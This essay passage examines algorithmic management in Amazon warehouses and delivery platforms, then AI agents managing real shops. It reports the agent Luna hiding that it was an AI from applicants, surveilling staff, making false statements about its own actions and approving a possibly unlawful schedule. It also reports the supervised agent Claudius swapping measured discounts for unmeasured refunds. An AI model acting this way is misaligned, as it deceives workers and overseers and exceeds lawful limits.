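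Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks to what the sociologist Michael Burawoy called *work games* in his 1979 factory study. Workers there competed to beat their production quotas, which made a dull job more bearable, but playing the game also meant accepting the quota. Similarly, a picker who takes pride in outwitting the rate is still trying to reach it, and has less reason to argue that it is too high. There was little collective action against the system in the interviews. It isn't possible to tell from them how common the tricks are, since Cheon recruited her interviewees from the forums where workers exchange them.

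### How platforms close the gaps

Couriers sometimes trick delivery platforms, whose managers may never meet them. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 current and former managers, most of them twice, from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers described couriers who faked their location, ran duplicate accounts or repeatedly rejected an order until the fee went up. Some couriers had worked with restaurants to place fake orders and share the money.

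Managers learn about these practices mostly from odd patterns in the data, such as a courier completing an implausible number of orders in a short time. Several said they found them by chance, and one said it could take a week or two. They then have to guess what the pattern means. They usually first check whether their own system is badly set up. If that doesn't explain it, they look at other signals, such as whether the courier's phone was near the restaurant. Their response depends on whether they think it is gaming, fraud or a protest, and on how much it costs the company.

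Delivery companies can easily misread why couriers reject orders or log off. A courier who rejects an order may be holding out for more money, or she may know that the restaurant always takes 40 minutes. Even a strike can be ambiguous. One manager said that if many couriers log off without notice, the company may assume that a competitor is paying more.

Once managers settle on an explanation, they change the system. One platform capped the fee at £45. If couriers kept rejecting an order for 15 minutes, the platform told the customer that no riders were available. It also introduced a two-digit code to confirm each delivery, because some couriers had been marking orders as delivered and keeping the food. "We patch it or fix it, they hack it," one manager said of couriers who reverse engineered the app.

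Dasgupta and colleagues argue that couriers unintentionally help build the controls over them, because every loophole they use shows the platform what to close. This may leave couriers less and less room to act over time. The argument seems right for the fee cap, which removed one of the few ways couriers could show that a job was badly priced. It is less convincing for the delivery code, because customers whose food never arrived also deserve protection, and managers pointed out that couriers who fake their location take work from those who don't.

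A platform can get very good at stopping couriers from departing from its instructions without getting any better at finding out when they were right to do so. Couriers might make their objections clearer by protesting together, but that doesn't necessarily put much pressure on the company. One manager estimated that a strike before Valentine's Day had cost the company about 13,000 in lost business and called this "peanuts".

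### Do people obey a machine's bad orders?

People may be more willing to resist an unethical instruction from an AI than from a human boss. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott ran four experiments in which participants received an unethical instruction from either a human or an AI supervisor, and those with the AI supervisor complied less. The researchers found that this was partly because participants saw the AI as having less of a mind.

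This is encouraging, but participants in an experiment can refuse without losing their income. The instructions were also recognisably unethical, whereas a dangerous instruction in a warehouse may be only a shelf number and a countdown. Ben might well refuse a machine's instruction to cheat a customer, yet follow one that sends him under the tape in aisle 9.

The workers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed deferred to their systems for more ordinary reasons, such as having to justify any departure from them. The crew member who wondered about the bar said that somebody came in to check whether staff were following the system and nagged them if they weren't. Staff complied because of these checks, not because they believed the system was right, and after a while they would drift back to doing what they preferred.

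They also disobeyed the system whether or not it was wrong. He said they went back to their own way because they didn't really like it. A company that counted how often they did this would learn that the staff were unhappy, but not which assignments were mistakes.

These findings are compatible because they concern different influences on whether people obey. Lanz and colleagues varied whether a person or a machine gave the order, and people resisted the machine more. Employers can also change the consequences of refusing, and severe enough consequences can presumably outweigh people's reluctance to take orders from software.

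### The editors who changed the bot

On Wikipedia, people managed to correct a system that judged their work. In 2010 Wikipedia introduced ClueBot, a program that automatically removed edits it classified as vandalism, such as spam or profanity. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a study of the bot's introduction, which Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and colleagues published in MIS Quarterly in January 2026. The bot caught about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism, but it could also remove what a volunteer had written in good faith.

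The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders during the bot's approval process. Editors couldn't change the program themselves, but they could take their objections to a committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could raise them with the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions, and its error rate fell over time.

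ClueBot only judged work and never assigned it, so the case covers half of what Ben's scanner does. The editors also had advantages that Ben lacks. They were volunteers, so they lost no pay by spending an evening arguing about the bot, and the time didn't count against an hourly rate. They could read each other's complaints, which made patterns of error easier to see. They also argued while the bot still needed approval, whereas some of the Amazon workers in Cheon and Erickson's study started the job without knowing how the company tracked them, and found out from colleagues or online searches.

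## Do managers see and stop the harm a system does to workers?

The people above Ben can limit the software's authority, as Wikipedia's committee did, but first they have to notice that it is doing harm. Ana has only one picking plan to check, and she can see whether it puts the paint tins on top of the lampshades. The manager of a building with 200 pickers is responsible for hundreds of thousands of instructions a week, and nearly all of them look harmless on their own.

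Suppose 6% of pickers are injured each year, and a higher target raises that to 7%. For a manager with 200 pickers, injuries rise from 12 a year to 14. She can't tell this increase apart from bad luck, but she sees the extra output on the first day. Among 400,000 workers, the same change would cause 4,000 more injuries a year, which anyone who added them up would notice. Head office may therefore be able to detect a harm that nobody could detect from a single building's injuries.

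Managers may leave a harmful system running because they don't see the harm, or because they see it and prefer the output. Better data helps managers who can't see the harm, but it does much less for workers whose managers already know about it.

### What managers see on the floor

*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's staff, describes a spreadsheet that managers seem to use at more than 60 Amazon warehouses. For one building on one day, it holds thousands of figures, including each worker's units per hour and how long packages have sat idle. A summary page compares the results with goals from the company's central systems. The report's description of the spreadsheet mentions no measure of injuries or pain. One low-level manager said that when a building misses its daily goals, managers must explain why to site and regional leaders.

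In at least several warehouses, low-level managers also have to "audit" the slowest workers every shift. One audit form requires them to ask the worker for her current rate and the day's goal. Another includes a check on whether she takes less than a second to read the screen and identify the number of items. A manager who disliked the audits told the staff, "What if that person's having a bad day?" But her superiors blamed poor results on missed audits. Although she was well placed to notice that a worker was in pain, her job was to make that worker go faster.

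Sometimes a manager looks into a case and still penalizes the worker. At a warehouse in Washington state, the system logged 48 idle minutes for a worker who said he had gone to the toilet several times. The manager confirmed that the toilet was open, excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and issued a written warning for the other 34. The manager gave this warning knowing the facts and having the power to change the number of minutes counted against the worker.

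Managers don't necessarily become more lenient when the software stops flagging people. Amazon paused automatic warnings for slow work in March 2020, and managers responded by writing up more workers for behaviour, attendance and safety. Some of those workers may have broken new pandemic rules, but the committee's staff see the increase as a sign that managers were intent on disciplining people.

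### Project Soteria

In the first months of the pandemic, injuries at Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. The company set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why. The team had data that a building manager lacks, covering about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks. It examined 42 possible influences on injuries, from the weight people lifted to the warnings they received.

The team found that faster work was associated with more injuries, and that in some buildings a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. The team attributed this doubling to stress and fear of dismissal. Over the next two years it made several proposals, and a separate team, Project Elderwand, made another. Some of these proposals concern *musculoskeletal disorders*, which are injuries to muscles, joints, tendons or nerves, such as a strained back.

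| Proposal | Evidence for it | What Amazon did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pause on warnings for slow work (2020) | Risk of injury doubled after a first warning in some buildings | Rejected it |
| Test more generous time off (2020) | 15% lower likelihood of a reported injury for every 15 extra hours | Rejected it |
| Flag the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5% (2020) | The same link between warnings and injuries | Adopted it in October 2020, later went back to 5% |
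| Give pickers a different job for at least a quarter of the shift (2021) | Half as many musculoskeletal disorders in a trial at one warehouse | Left no evidence of making it permanent |
| Wait 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brings the next shelf (2022) | Faster work went with more injuries in robotics buildings | Cancelled the planned trial |
| Limit pickers to 1,940 items a shift (Elderwand, about 2021) | More items meant more strain on the lower back | Dropped it after a small trial |

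According to the team's August 2020 report, leaders turned down the first two proposals because they wanted more detailed ones that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or delaying deliveries. The team then began to study what it called the "injury-productivity trade-off". In one calculation, it found that pickers could handle up to 341 items an hour instead of 282 without raising the number of injuries, provided that Amazon also filled every job, increased unpaid time off more than sevenfold and issued far more warnings, which the same report had linked to injuries. The committee's staff found no evidence that Amazon adopted this plan.

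The job rotation trial suggests that making work safer doesn't always reduce output much. Pickers slowed from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end they were faster than when the trial began. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, though it gave the staff no evidence connecting this to the trial.

### A second team disagrees

After Soteria proposed slowing the robots, Amazon's leaders asked another internal team, Core AI, to review Soteria's work. Contrary to Soteria's findings, Core AI reported that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some people are both slower and more likely to get hurt, a quality it called "frailty", and advised against the trial.

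Core AI acknowledged a serious weakness in this result. It couldn't follow individuals over time, so some of the slow workers may have been slow because they were already hurt. One man told the Senate HELP Committee's staff that he used to pick 212 items an hour and could manage only 55 after injuring his shoulder. Core AI also knew how fast people worked but not how fast Amazon expected them to work, so it couldn't test whether high targets make people rush.

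Soteria's results could have a similar problem. Suppose a picker's back starts to ache, she slows down, gets a warning, and reports the injury a week later. Her risk appears to rise after the warning even if the warning did nothing. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, testified that Soteria had failed to account for other possible causes, and the pandemic changed many things at once. Time off may also reduce reported injuries partly because a sore worker stays home and never reports the injury.

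A third Amazon study, from 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in robotics buildings but a weak one or none in several other types of building, and it found no explanation for the difference. On this evidence, a faster pace probably causes some injuries, but nobody has shown how many. Slowing the robots in some buildings and not others would have been a good way to measure the effect.

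### A limit on picking

Elderwand estimated how many items a person could pick in a ten-hour shift before the strain on the lower back became excessive. Its upper limit was 1,940, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks. Pickers in the robotics buildings averaged 2,398, and in some buildings they exceeded 3,000.

The team estimated that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%, which looks optimistic. It seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to the number of items, because going from 2,398 items to 1,940 is also a 19.1% cut. The team also estimated that each extra 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%, which would make the benefit only 3% or 4%.

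Elderwand's plan was for the software to enforce the limit of 1,940. If a picker was working too fast to stay under it, her screen would stop giving her items until she had rested. Amazon first ran a small trial to look for operational problems, and the team knew it would be too small to show any effect on injuries. The company then abandoned the idea and said the tool hadn't worked. According to a company witness, this was because the software couldn't enforce the limit. The trial therefore gave Amazon a reason to fix the software or lower its targets, but no evidence that the limit was wrong. Pickers in robotics buildings told the committee's staff they were expected to pick as many as 450 items an hour, roughly twice that limit.

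Amazon kept a programme in which the screen offers a 30-second break each hour for stretching or breathing. According to one of its own documents, these breaks had not reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon rejected the Senate report as selective and outdated. It called Soteria's analysis unsound and said the company had never used it. It also pointed out that between 2019 and 2023 its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries that made workers miss at least a day of work fell by 75%, even as deliveries became faster.

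Those are large improvements, but they don't show that a faster working pace is safe. Amazon attributes its faster delivery to storing products closer to customers rather than pushing people harder. The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the warehouses are compared with others. The staff put Amazon's 2023 injury rate more than 30% above the warehousing average, while the company compares its large warehouses with those of other employers that have over 1,000 workers.

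Amazon has a better argument in a case from Washington state, where regulators had cited it for unsafe work. After six weeks of testimony, a judge cancelled the citations because the state hadn't shown that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the ruling was upheld on appeal, though the Senate HELP Committee's staff reported in December 2024 that the state planned to challenge the outcome. The judge heard experts from both sides. The committee's staff worked for its majority under Senator Bernie Sanders. They had 135 interviews, but Amazon gave them only 285 documents, nearly half of which were training materials for first-aid staff.

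Still, the judge's finding about the pace doesn't show what Amazon's leaders thought when they rejected Soteria's first proposals. The 2020 documents give productivity as the reason, and the criticism of Soteria's methods came two years later. That is fairly good evidence that leaders had been warned of harm and put output first. The 2022 decision is harder to judge, because by then they also had Core AI's study and may have believed it. Of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues list, head office clearly had the power to act and a good deal of knowledge, but its intentions are in doubt.

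Floor managers could see individual workers struggling, but probably not the pattern across buildings, and they were accountable for targets set by their superiors. An employee responsible for preventing injuries told the staff that when he raised the pace of work as a hazard, his superiors laughed and told him to forget about it.

Amazon also says its software has made the work safer by directing people to store and pick items between mid-thigh and shoulder height. It reports that this has reduced the forces on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. So engineers can make a system account for physical strain, at least when this doesn't require anyone to work more slowly.

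Workers can also report hazards and near misses through an app, and Amazon says that in 2023 it acted on more than 200,000 pieces of feedback from the app. Such an app could have got Ben's dark aisle closed, but it would help less with a target that is a fifth too high.

### Suspended first, cleared later

Delivery and ride-hailing companies have less excuse for missing a wrongful deactivation, because the worker usually tells them about it. The campaign group Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas for *The Gig Trap* (2025). Forty had lost access to an account at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform eventually found they had done nothing wrong.

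Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate. It may be right, but fewer than 20 people reported being cleared, and the survey didn't use a random sample. The true share of mistakes could also be higher than the share of reversals, since more than a third of the deactivated workers couldn't work out how to appeal.

Favor, a Texas delivery company, deactivated Lucy M.'s courier account in November 2020 for supposedly failing to complete a delivery. She sent photographs and location data to prove that she had completed it, and got her account back a week later. By then she had fallen behind on her rent. Favor collects its couriers' precise locations, so it may already have had some of this evidence when it suspended her.

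Shipt told Sandra C., one of its grocery shoppers, that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60, or less than 2%. She took the course because it seemed easier than appealing, but Shipt then deactivated her for not taking it. She had to repeat it twice before she could work again, and estimates that she lost hundreds of dollars that week. Her decision not to appeal was sensible, but it gave Shipt one less reason to check its lateness figure.

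Workers generally have to appeal through the app or by email, and Human Rights Watch found that the call-centre staff who answer have little authority to overturn a decision. A staff member may see that Lucy's photographs are genuine and want to help her, but be unable to. The explanation lies with the managers who decided how much authority and time the reviewers would get.

Managers have a financial reason to spend little on reviewing suspensions. Suppose a platform suspends 100 couriers, 50 of them wrongly, and takes a week to clear the innocent ones. If each would have earned $500 that week, they lose $25,000 in total. Reviewers who could settle every case within a day might cost the platform $5,000 and save the couriers more than $21,000. But the platform gets none of those savings, and it loses few deliveries during the suspensions if other couriers are available. It could therefore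 keep the slow process even if nobody there wants to punish innocent people.

The platform evidence is therefore more ambiguous than Amazon's 2020 documents. Lucy's and Sandra's cases are consistent with a company that failed to examine information it already had, but they don't show whether senior managers had counted the wrongful suspensions and decided to accept them.

Amazon told Human Rights Watch that it doesn't use automated technology to terminate Flex drivers, who deliver parcels in their own cars. "There is always a human involved," it wrote. Like the company's reply about Baltimore, this doesn't show whether the review is meaningful. It also doesn't cover lesser penalties. A Flex driver in Houston said his standing fell to "At-Risk", the level at which a driver may lose the account, after the warehouse sent him out an hour late and one address was inaccessible. He explained this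 by email, but said the company didn't care.

Shipt offers its best-paid orders to the shoppers with the highest ratings, but it makes some allowance for unfair ratings. It says it leaves each shopper's lowest rating out of the average, and in November 2022 it was testing a way to disregard low ratings from customers who routinely give no reason. Such a filter could protect shoppers who never appeal, which a support worker correcting one rating at a time could not do.

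Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) still describes systems that can suspend people, often without transparency or an effective way to challenge the decision.

### Managers' own doubts

Many managers have noticed problems with the systems they use. In the six-country survey behind the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, nearly two-thirds of managers who used algorithmic management tools reported at least one concern, though their concerns varied. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, followed by inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health and logic that managers couldn't follow, both at 27%.

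Managers who can't follow a system's logic may be unable to tell when it is harming someone, while those who report that it doesn't protect workers' health already see a problem, or think they do. The survey therefore supports both explanations for inaction, though it doesn't show whether the worried managers tried to change anything. These managers may also have reasons to keep the tools, since the full study, the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, found that managers often thought the tools improved their own job satisfaction.

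Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits, a complaints channel or consultation with workers. The OECD calls this encouraging but wants more research on whether the safeguards work. A firm could be counted even if its only safeguard was a set of unread guidelines. Soteria was a far more elaborate safeguard, but Amazon's leaders still turned down the team's main proposals.

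An experiment could test more directly what a human overseer adds. *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) compares a human manager, an algorithm, and an algorithm with a human overseer. The preliminary findings suggest that adding the overseer can improve decisions and increase workers' trust, but the summary doesn't give the size of either effect. Trust alone would be a poor measure, since workers might trust an overseer who never changes anything. An experiment could also usefully pay some overseers according to their workers' output, to see whether they still step in when doing so lowers their pay.

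## What happens when an AI agent is the manager?

Ben's scanner has no button for reporting that an aisle has no lights. If his manager were an AI agent built on a language model, he could write "aisle 9 is dark and taped off", and the agent might send him to aisle 4 and email the electrician. A few small businesses have had managers like this since 2026. The best documented of these businesses is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that the AI research company Andon Labs opened in April 2026 and gave to an agent called Luna to run.

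### A boss you can argue with

A dispatch algorithm works from inputs that engineers chose in advance, such as locations and scan times. An agent reads ordinary language, so workers can tell it about things nobody planned for. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The staff corrected Mona in a short conversation, without an engineer, but only after the café had bought the eggs.

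The same openness lets people talk an agent into bad decisions, whereas a courier can game a dispatch algorithm but can't persuade it. Andon Labs had earlier worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

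An agent can also explain its decisions. Ben never learns why he got aisle 9, but Luna's staff could ask for a reason and check the facts in it. They would still have to be careful, because a language model can give a convincing reason that isn't the real one.

The other big difference is memory. Amazon's software applies its idle-time rule to every scanner because the rule is in the code. An agent works from the text in front of it, which can't hold months of emails, so it keeps notes and looks them up as needed. If the agent never opens the file that contains a rule, the rule has no effect, and the agent gets no warning that it missed the rule.

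### Luna opens a shop

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and ran the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras. Customers ordered by talking to Luna on a wired telephone.

Luna advertised for staff on the jobs site Indeed, interviewed people by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked, and said that mentioning this in the listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Leaving it out is a sensible way to fill a vacancy quickly, but applicants who would have been put off had an obvious interest in knowing.

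The magazine Success reports that Luna paid women $2 an hour less than the man it hired. With so few workers, the gap could reflect experience or how hard each person bargained. An employer would still want someone to look into it, and Luna was badly placed to do so because it had negotiated the pay.

Luna used the cameras to watch staff as well as the shop. Luna changed the employee handbook after footage showed an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, lists the surveillance and Luna's false statements about its own actions as harms to workers.

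Many of Luna's mistakes were harmless. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 extras on sale. When it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, it picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with a location menu. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

In June, two visitors had a more serious problem. John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, wanted to buy two mugs, but Luna was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't take cash, a card or any other payment because nobody had authorised it. Torous and Noorily then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, dealing with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken. The employee was in much the same position as Ben. He or she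 could see exactly what was wrong and could presumably have put $40 in a drawer, but had no authority to do so and couldn't reach Luna to argue for it.

### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

Luna wrote a handbook six days before it hired anyone. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, which summarised a report by The Decoder, the worker once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The worker had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

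Luna did nothing about the pattern because it had lost track of its own handbook. Eventually staff at Andon Labs told it to do "a deep memory search" for the rules and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit" (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026). Luna found the handbook and suggested a warning. A person at the lab replied that the employee had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna then reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative.

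People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that a human deliver the news in a conversation. On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person, but acknowledged that "we had to remind her to act".

Accounts differ on whether the worker had been warned before that. The Next Web describes months of progressive warnings and extra training. But an earlier report by Andon Labs, which covered Luna and Mona together, counted 27 unexcused late arrivals and no warnings. Both accounts could be true if the warnings came after that report, or if people at the lab gave them. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that a staff member told the agent about the earlier warnings, so even if Luna had issued them, they were no longer in its context.

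Whether the dismissal was fair depends a lot on whether the worker was warned in writing. Suppose a worker arrives late 14 times and her boss says a friendly "no worries" each time. She will reasonably conclude that the boss doesn't mind. If the boss then rediscovers a rule from April and applies it to the whole record, she loses her job for something she had good reason to think was allowed. A strict manager who warned her in the first week would have treated her better. If the dismissed worker did get a written warning, most of this objection disappears.

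Software in warehouses and on platforms tends to make the opposite mistake, penalising workers for jammed conveyors and closed roads. Those workers have a reason to complain, but one whose lateness goes unrecorded has no reason to remind the manager about the handbook, even though the owner and any colleague who has to cover lose out. Luna and Mona also approved all 26 requests for time off. According to the newsletter LobsterBlog, seven of those came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed.

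### Would another model have done the same?

Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and more capable models were more consistent. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and the lab hasn't said why. The lab also tested GPT-4o, a much older model with a reputation for flattering its users, after someone online predicted that it wouldn't fire anyone. GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

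Three runs per model are too few for fine comparisons. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time has about an even chance of doing so in all three runs. A model that recommends it 20% of the time, as GPT-4o did, has the same chance of never doing so. Terra may therefore be no more reluctant than GPT-4o to recommend dismissal.

The replays also seem to test something narrower than whether an AI would fire someone. If they reused the lab's prompts, as seems likely, they show what a model recommends after a person has told it to find the rule and consider the worker's future. Luna's failure came in the weeks before anyone asked it to do this.

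The models did worse at choosing a replacement. One applicant's history contained several warning signs, but the models recommended hiring in all 21 replays and treated frequent job changes as broad experience. After Andon Labs reminded them how the dismissed worker had behaved, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna couldn't reach any of the applicant's referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring, as the models did in 17 of the replays. The lab then required one confirmed reference. Nobody could confirm one, so the applicant didn't get the job.

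This is better evidence of working oversight than the dismissal is. The lab disagreed with the agent, had the authority to impose a condition, and changed the outcome. The correction also had to be specific. A reminder of what had gone wrong last time got most of the models to ask for references, but not to treat the missing references as a reason to stop.

### What the staff thought

Luna's employees don't seem to have found working for it frightening. One part-timer told Pirate Wires (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal didn't unsettle him, because he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more that Luna wasn't running the shop profitably.

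Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, drawing on an article in TIME, gives a very different impression. It reports that employees called having an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting", but doesn't explain what disgusted them. A job can be easy and still feel demeaning. The business also has only a handful of staff, so the difference between the two reports may largely reflect which employee each journalist met.

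In Stockholm the baristas started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the odd things Mona had ordered. Anyone visiting from the lab could also see from it what needed correcting. The Amazon pickers who scanned barcodes from a printed sheet hid their workaround because they could be penalized if it was discovered, whereas the baristas presumably displayed Mona's errors because they didn't expect to be punished for it.

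The workers were secure because Andon Labs, not the agents, legally employs everyone at the San Francisco shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. In its launch announcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), the lab promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and then added "For now." A worker whose income depended on Luna might have found the situation less funny.

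Leniency may not last either. Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, thinks a human boss would have fired this worker much sooner, so he doesn't see the dismissal as showing that an AI boss would be more ruthless. But he also says that companies increasingly train models to be more ruthless and to follow goals. The replays are only weak evidence for his concern, because recommending dismissal after 17 late arrivals, under a written rule, is ordinary management. A test of ruthlessness would need a case where the profitable decision was unfair.

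### Who was overseeing Luna?

*On Running a Real Business*, a post published under the name of the AI agent Luna, describes Luna approving orders for tinned seafood, art deals and changes to the staff schedule without human sign-off. When a tool broke or a decision was beyond it, Luna asked "the Board", presumably people at Andon Labs. The post also claims that Luna was responsible for the results: "If this store fails, it's my failure." But Luna has neither wages nor a professional reputation to lose. The money belonged to the lab, which was also legally responsible for the staff.

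Asking the Board is a reasonable arrangement for problems that the agent notices. Luna immediately reported a broken checkout tool, which produced an error. The forgotten handbook produced no error, so the lab had to spot the problem itself. It could do so because its founders were "monitoring every interaction", as they told Observer in *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The company also publishes some of what it finds. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) presents safety incidents and examples of models misbehaving in its vending machine work. This much monitoring does not quite match the company's slogan on the start-up investor Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page, "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

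A business that used agents to save on managers couldn't give them so much attention. Suppose a chain has 30 shops, and the agent in each sends or receives 200 messages a day. At ten seconds a message, reading one day's messages would take nearly 17 hours. The owner would probably read only what the agents flagged. In Luna's case, that would have included the checkout tool but not the late arrivals.

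Andon Labs also both designed Luna and employed the staff, so the same people understood how Luna's memory worked and had authority over the workers. They recognised that a rule had dropped out of Luna's active memory and knew what to type to restore it. An ordinary shop owner would have bought the agent from a software company. She might notice that it tolerated lateness and assume this was its management style. The software company's engineers could have explained the memory problem, but they wouldn't know that anyone was late.

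One drawback of combining the roles is that nobody independent reviewed the dismissal. Andon Labs studies what agents do, and wrote that it hadn't been sure current models would make such a decision, so its question to Luna was both an act of management and part of an experiment. LobsterBlog argues that Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab made clear it wanted that result. The other accounts don't quite support that. Telling Luna about an earlier written warning gave it a fact that, under the handbook, would change an honest manager's answer too. But asking whether a particular worker is "really the right fit" does lean toward dismissal. The lab could instead have asked Luna to review everyone's attendance against the handbook and seen what it proposed.

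The lab had reasons to wait as long as it did before intervening. Petersson said the lab intervenes when a decision is illegal or unethical, and otherwise lets the agent show what it can do. He told Good Morning America that the lab wanted to measure failures that developers might want to remove from later models. Weeks of unpunished lateness are a useful finding for that purpose, but for a shopkeeper they mean the shop opens late for weeks.

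Even applying the lab's stated threshold requires someone who knows the law. Luna approved a schedule of shifts on seven days a week, which may have breached California's labour rules, and Andon Labs would have been responsible. In Sweden, labour authorities with no stake in the experiment inspected the café, and it passed.

Petersson blamed the shop's losses on lenient management and a lack of business sense. The balance fell by $38,800, from $100,000 to $61,200. (The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports a $62,000 loss, but that figure looks like the remaining balance.) Rent was about $7,500 a month, so if it came out of the same account, four months of rent would explain $30,000 of the $38,800. A punctual employee wouldn't have saved the shop, and the size of the loss is weak evidence of how well Luna managed people.

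### Putting one AI above another

If people can't read everything, a company might ask a second AI to supervise the first. Anthropic tried a version of this in the later phase of Project Vend, when it made an agent called Seymour Cash the "CEO" over Claudius, partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away.

Anthropic reports that discounts fell by about 80% and that Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the entire sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite its CEO.

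Claudius had mostly replaced discounts with other concessions for which nobody had set a target, so someone who saw only the discounts would have thought the supervision was working. The supervisor also seems to have shared the leniency of the agent it supervised, much as two coding agents can agree on the same wrong answer. A second model might do better at a narrower job, such as checking each late arrival against the handbook and alerting a person at the third. Ordinary software could do this too, because it requires no judgement about kindness.

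Luna's experience isn't unusual in this small field. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company staffed by AI agents and had one of them, called Megan, supervise a human intern. He told Scientific American that it went poorly.

### Managing a mixed team

Researchers are working on AI agents that manage larger operations by dividing work between people and other AI systems. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, which Masters and colleagues published in October 2025, calls this a Manager Agent. It breaks a goal into tasks, works out which tasks must wait for others, gives each to a person or an AI, and changes the plan as results come in.

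The paper models this as a *partially observable stochastic game*. It is a game in the mathematical sense because the manager and workers each choose their own actions, stochastic because chance affects what happens next, and partially observable because none of them sees the whole situation. Luna's shop fits this description quite well. A bus breaks down, the worker decides whether to mention it, and Luna can see only that the door is still locked 68 minutes after opening time.

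Masters and colleagues tested managers built on GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, on 20 simulated projects. The managers struggled to reach the goal, respect the constraints and finish quickly at the same time. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the result is a poor guide to what an AI manager could do today, but the conflict between the three aims is likely to persist. For example, a manager under pressure to finish has a reason to break a limit on working hours by scheduling work on a seventh day. The paper lists compliance with such rules among the problems still to solve. Because the workers were simulated, the tests also can't show what happens when a real person is tired, objects to an order or stops answering messages.

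### Hiring a stranger for an hour

An agent can direct people without running a shop or employing staff. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents find and pay people for physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building. The number of people listed on such a site is a bad measure of how much work is done through it, because registering costs almost nothing and a person can stay listed for months without a job. A better measure would be the number of completed, paid tasks, excluding those that companies commission as publicity.

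In an Andon Labs trial, an AI agent hired a man for a single task. According to the website of Progkids, an education company, communication was clear, payment was fast and he was satisfied. The organisers had contacted him separately to ask whether he was satisfied. Having an AI coordinator changed almost nothing, because this kind of job already needs little supervision.

Afterwards the lab asked what an agent should pay if the legal minimum is $12 an hour, the market rate $15 and a living wage $18. An agent told to keep costs down will probably offer $12. Over 1,000 hours of work, that saves $6,000 compared with the living wage. The person whose money it is may never have considered the question, and may not even know that her agent has hired anyone. If the agent tells a worker to climb a ladder in the rain to photograph a roof, he can refuse and lose the fee. But to get the instruction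 changed, he would have to persuade the agent, because he has no supervisor or colleagues and may well not know whose roof it is.

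## Who is held responsible when something goes wrong?

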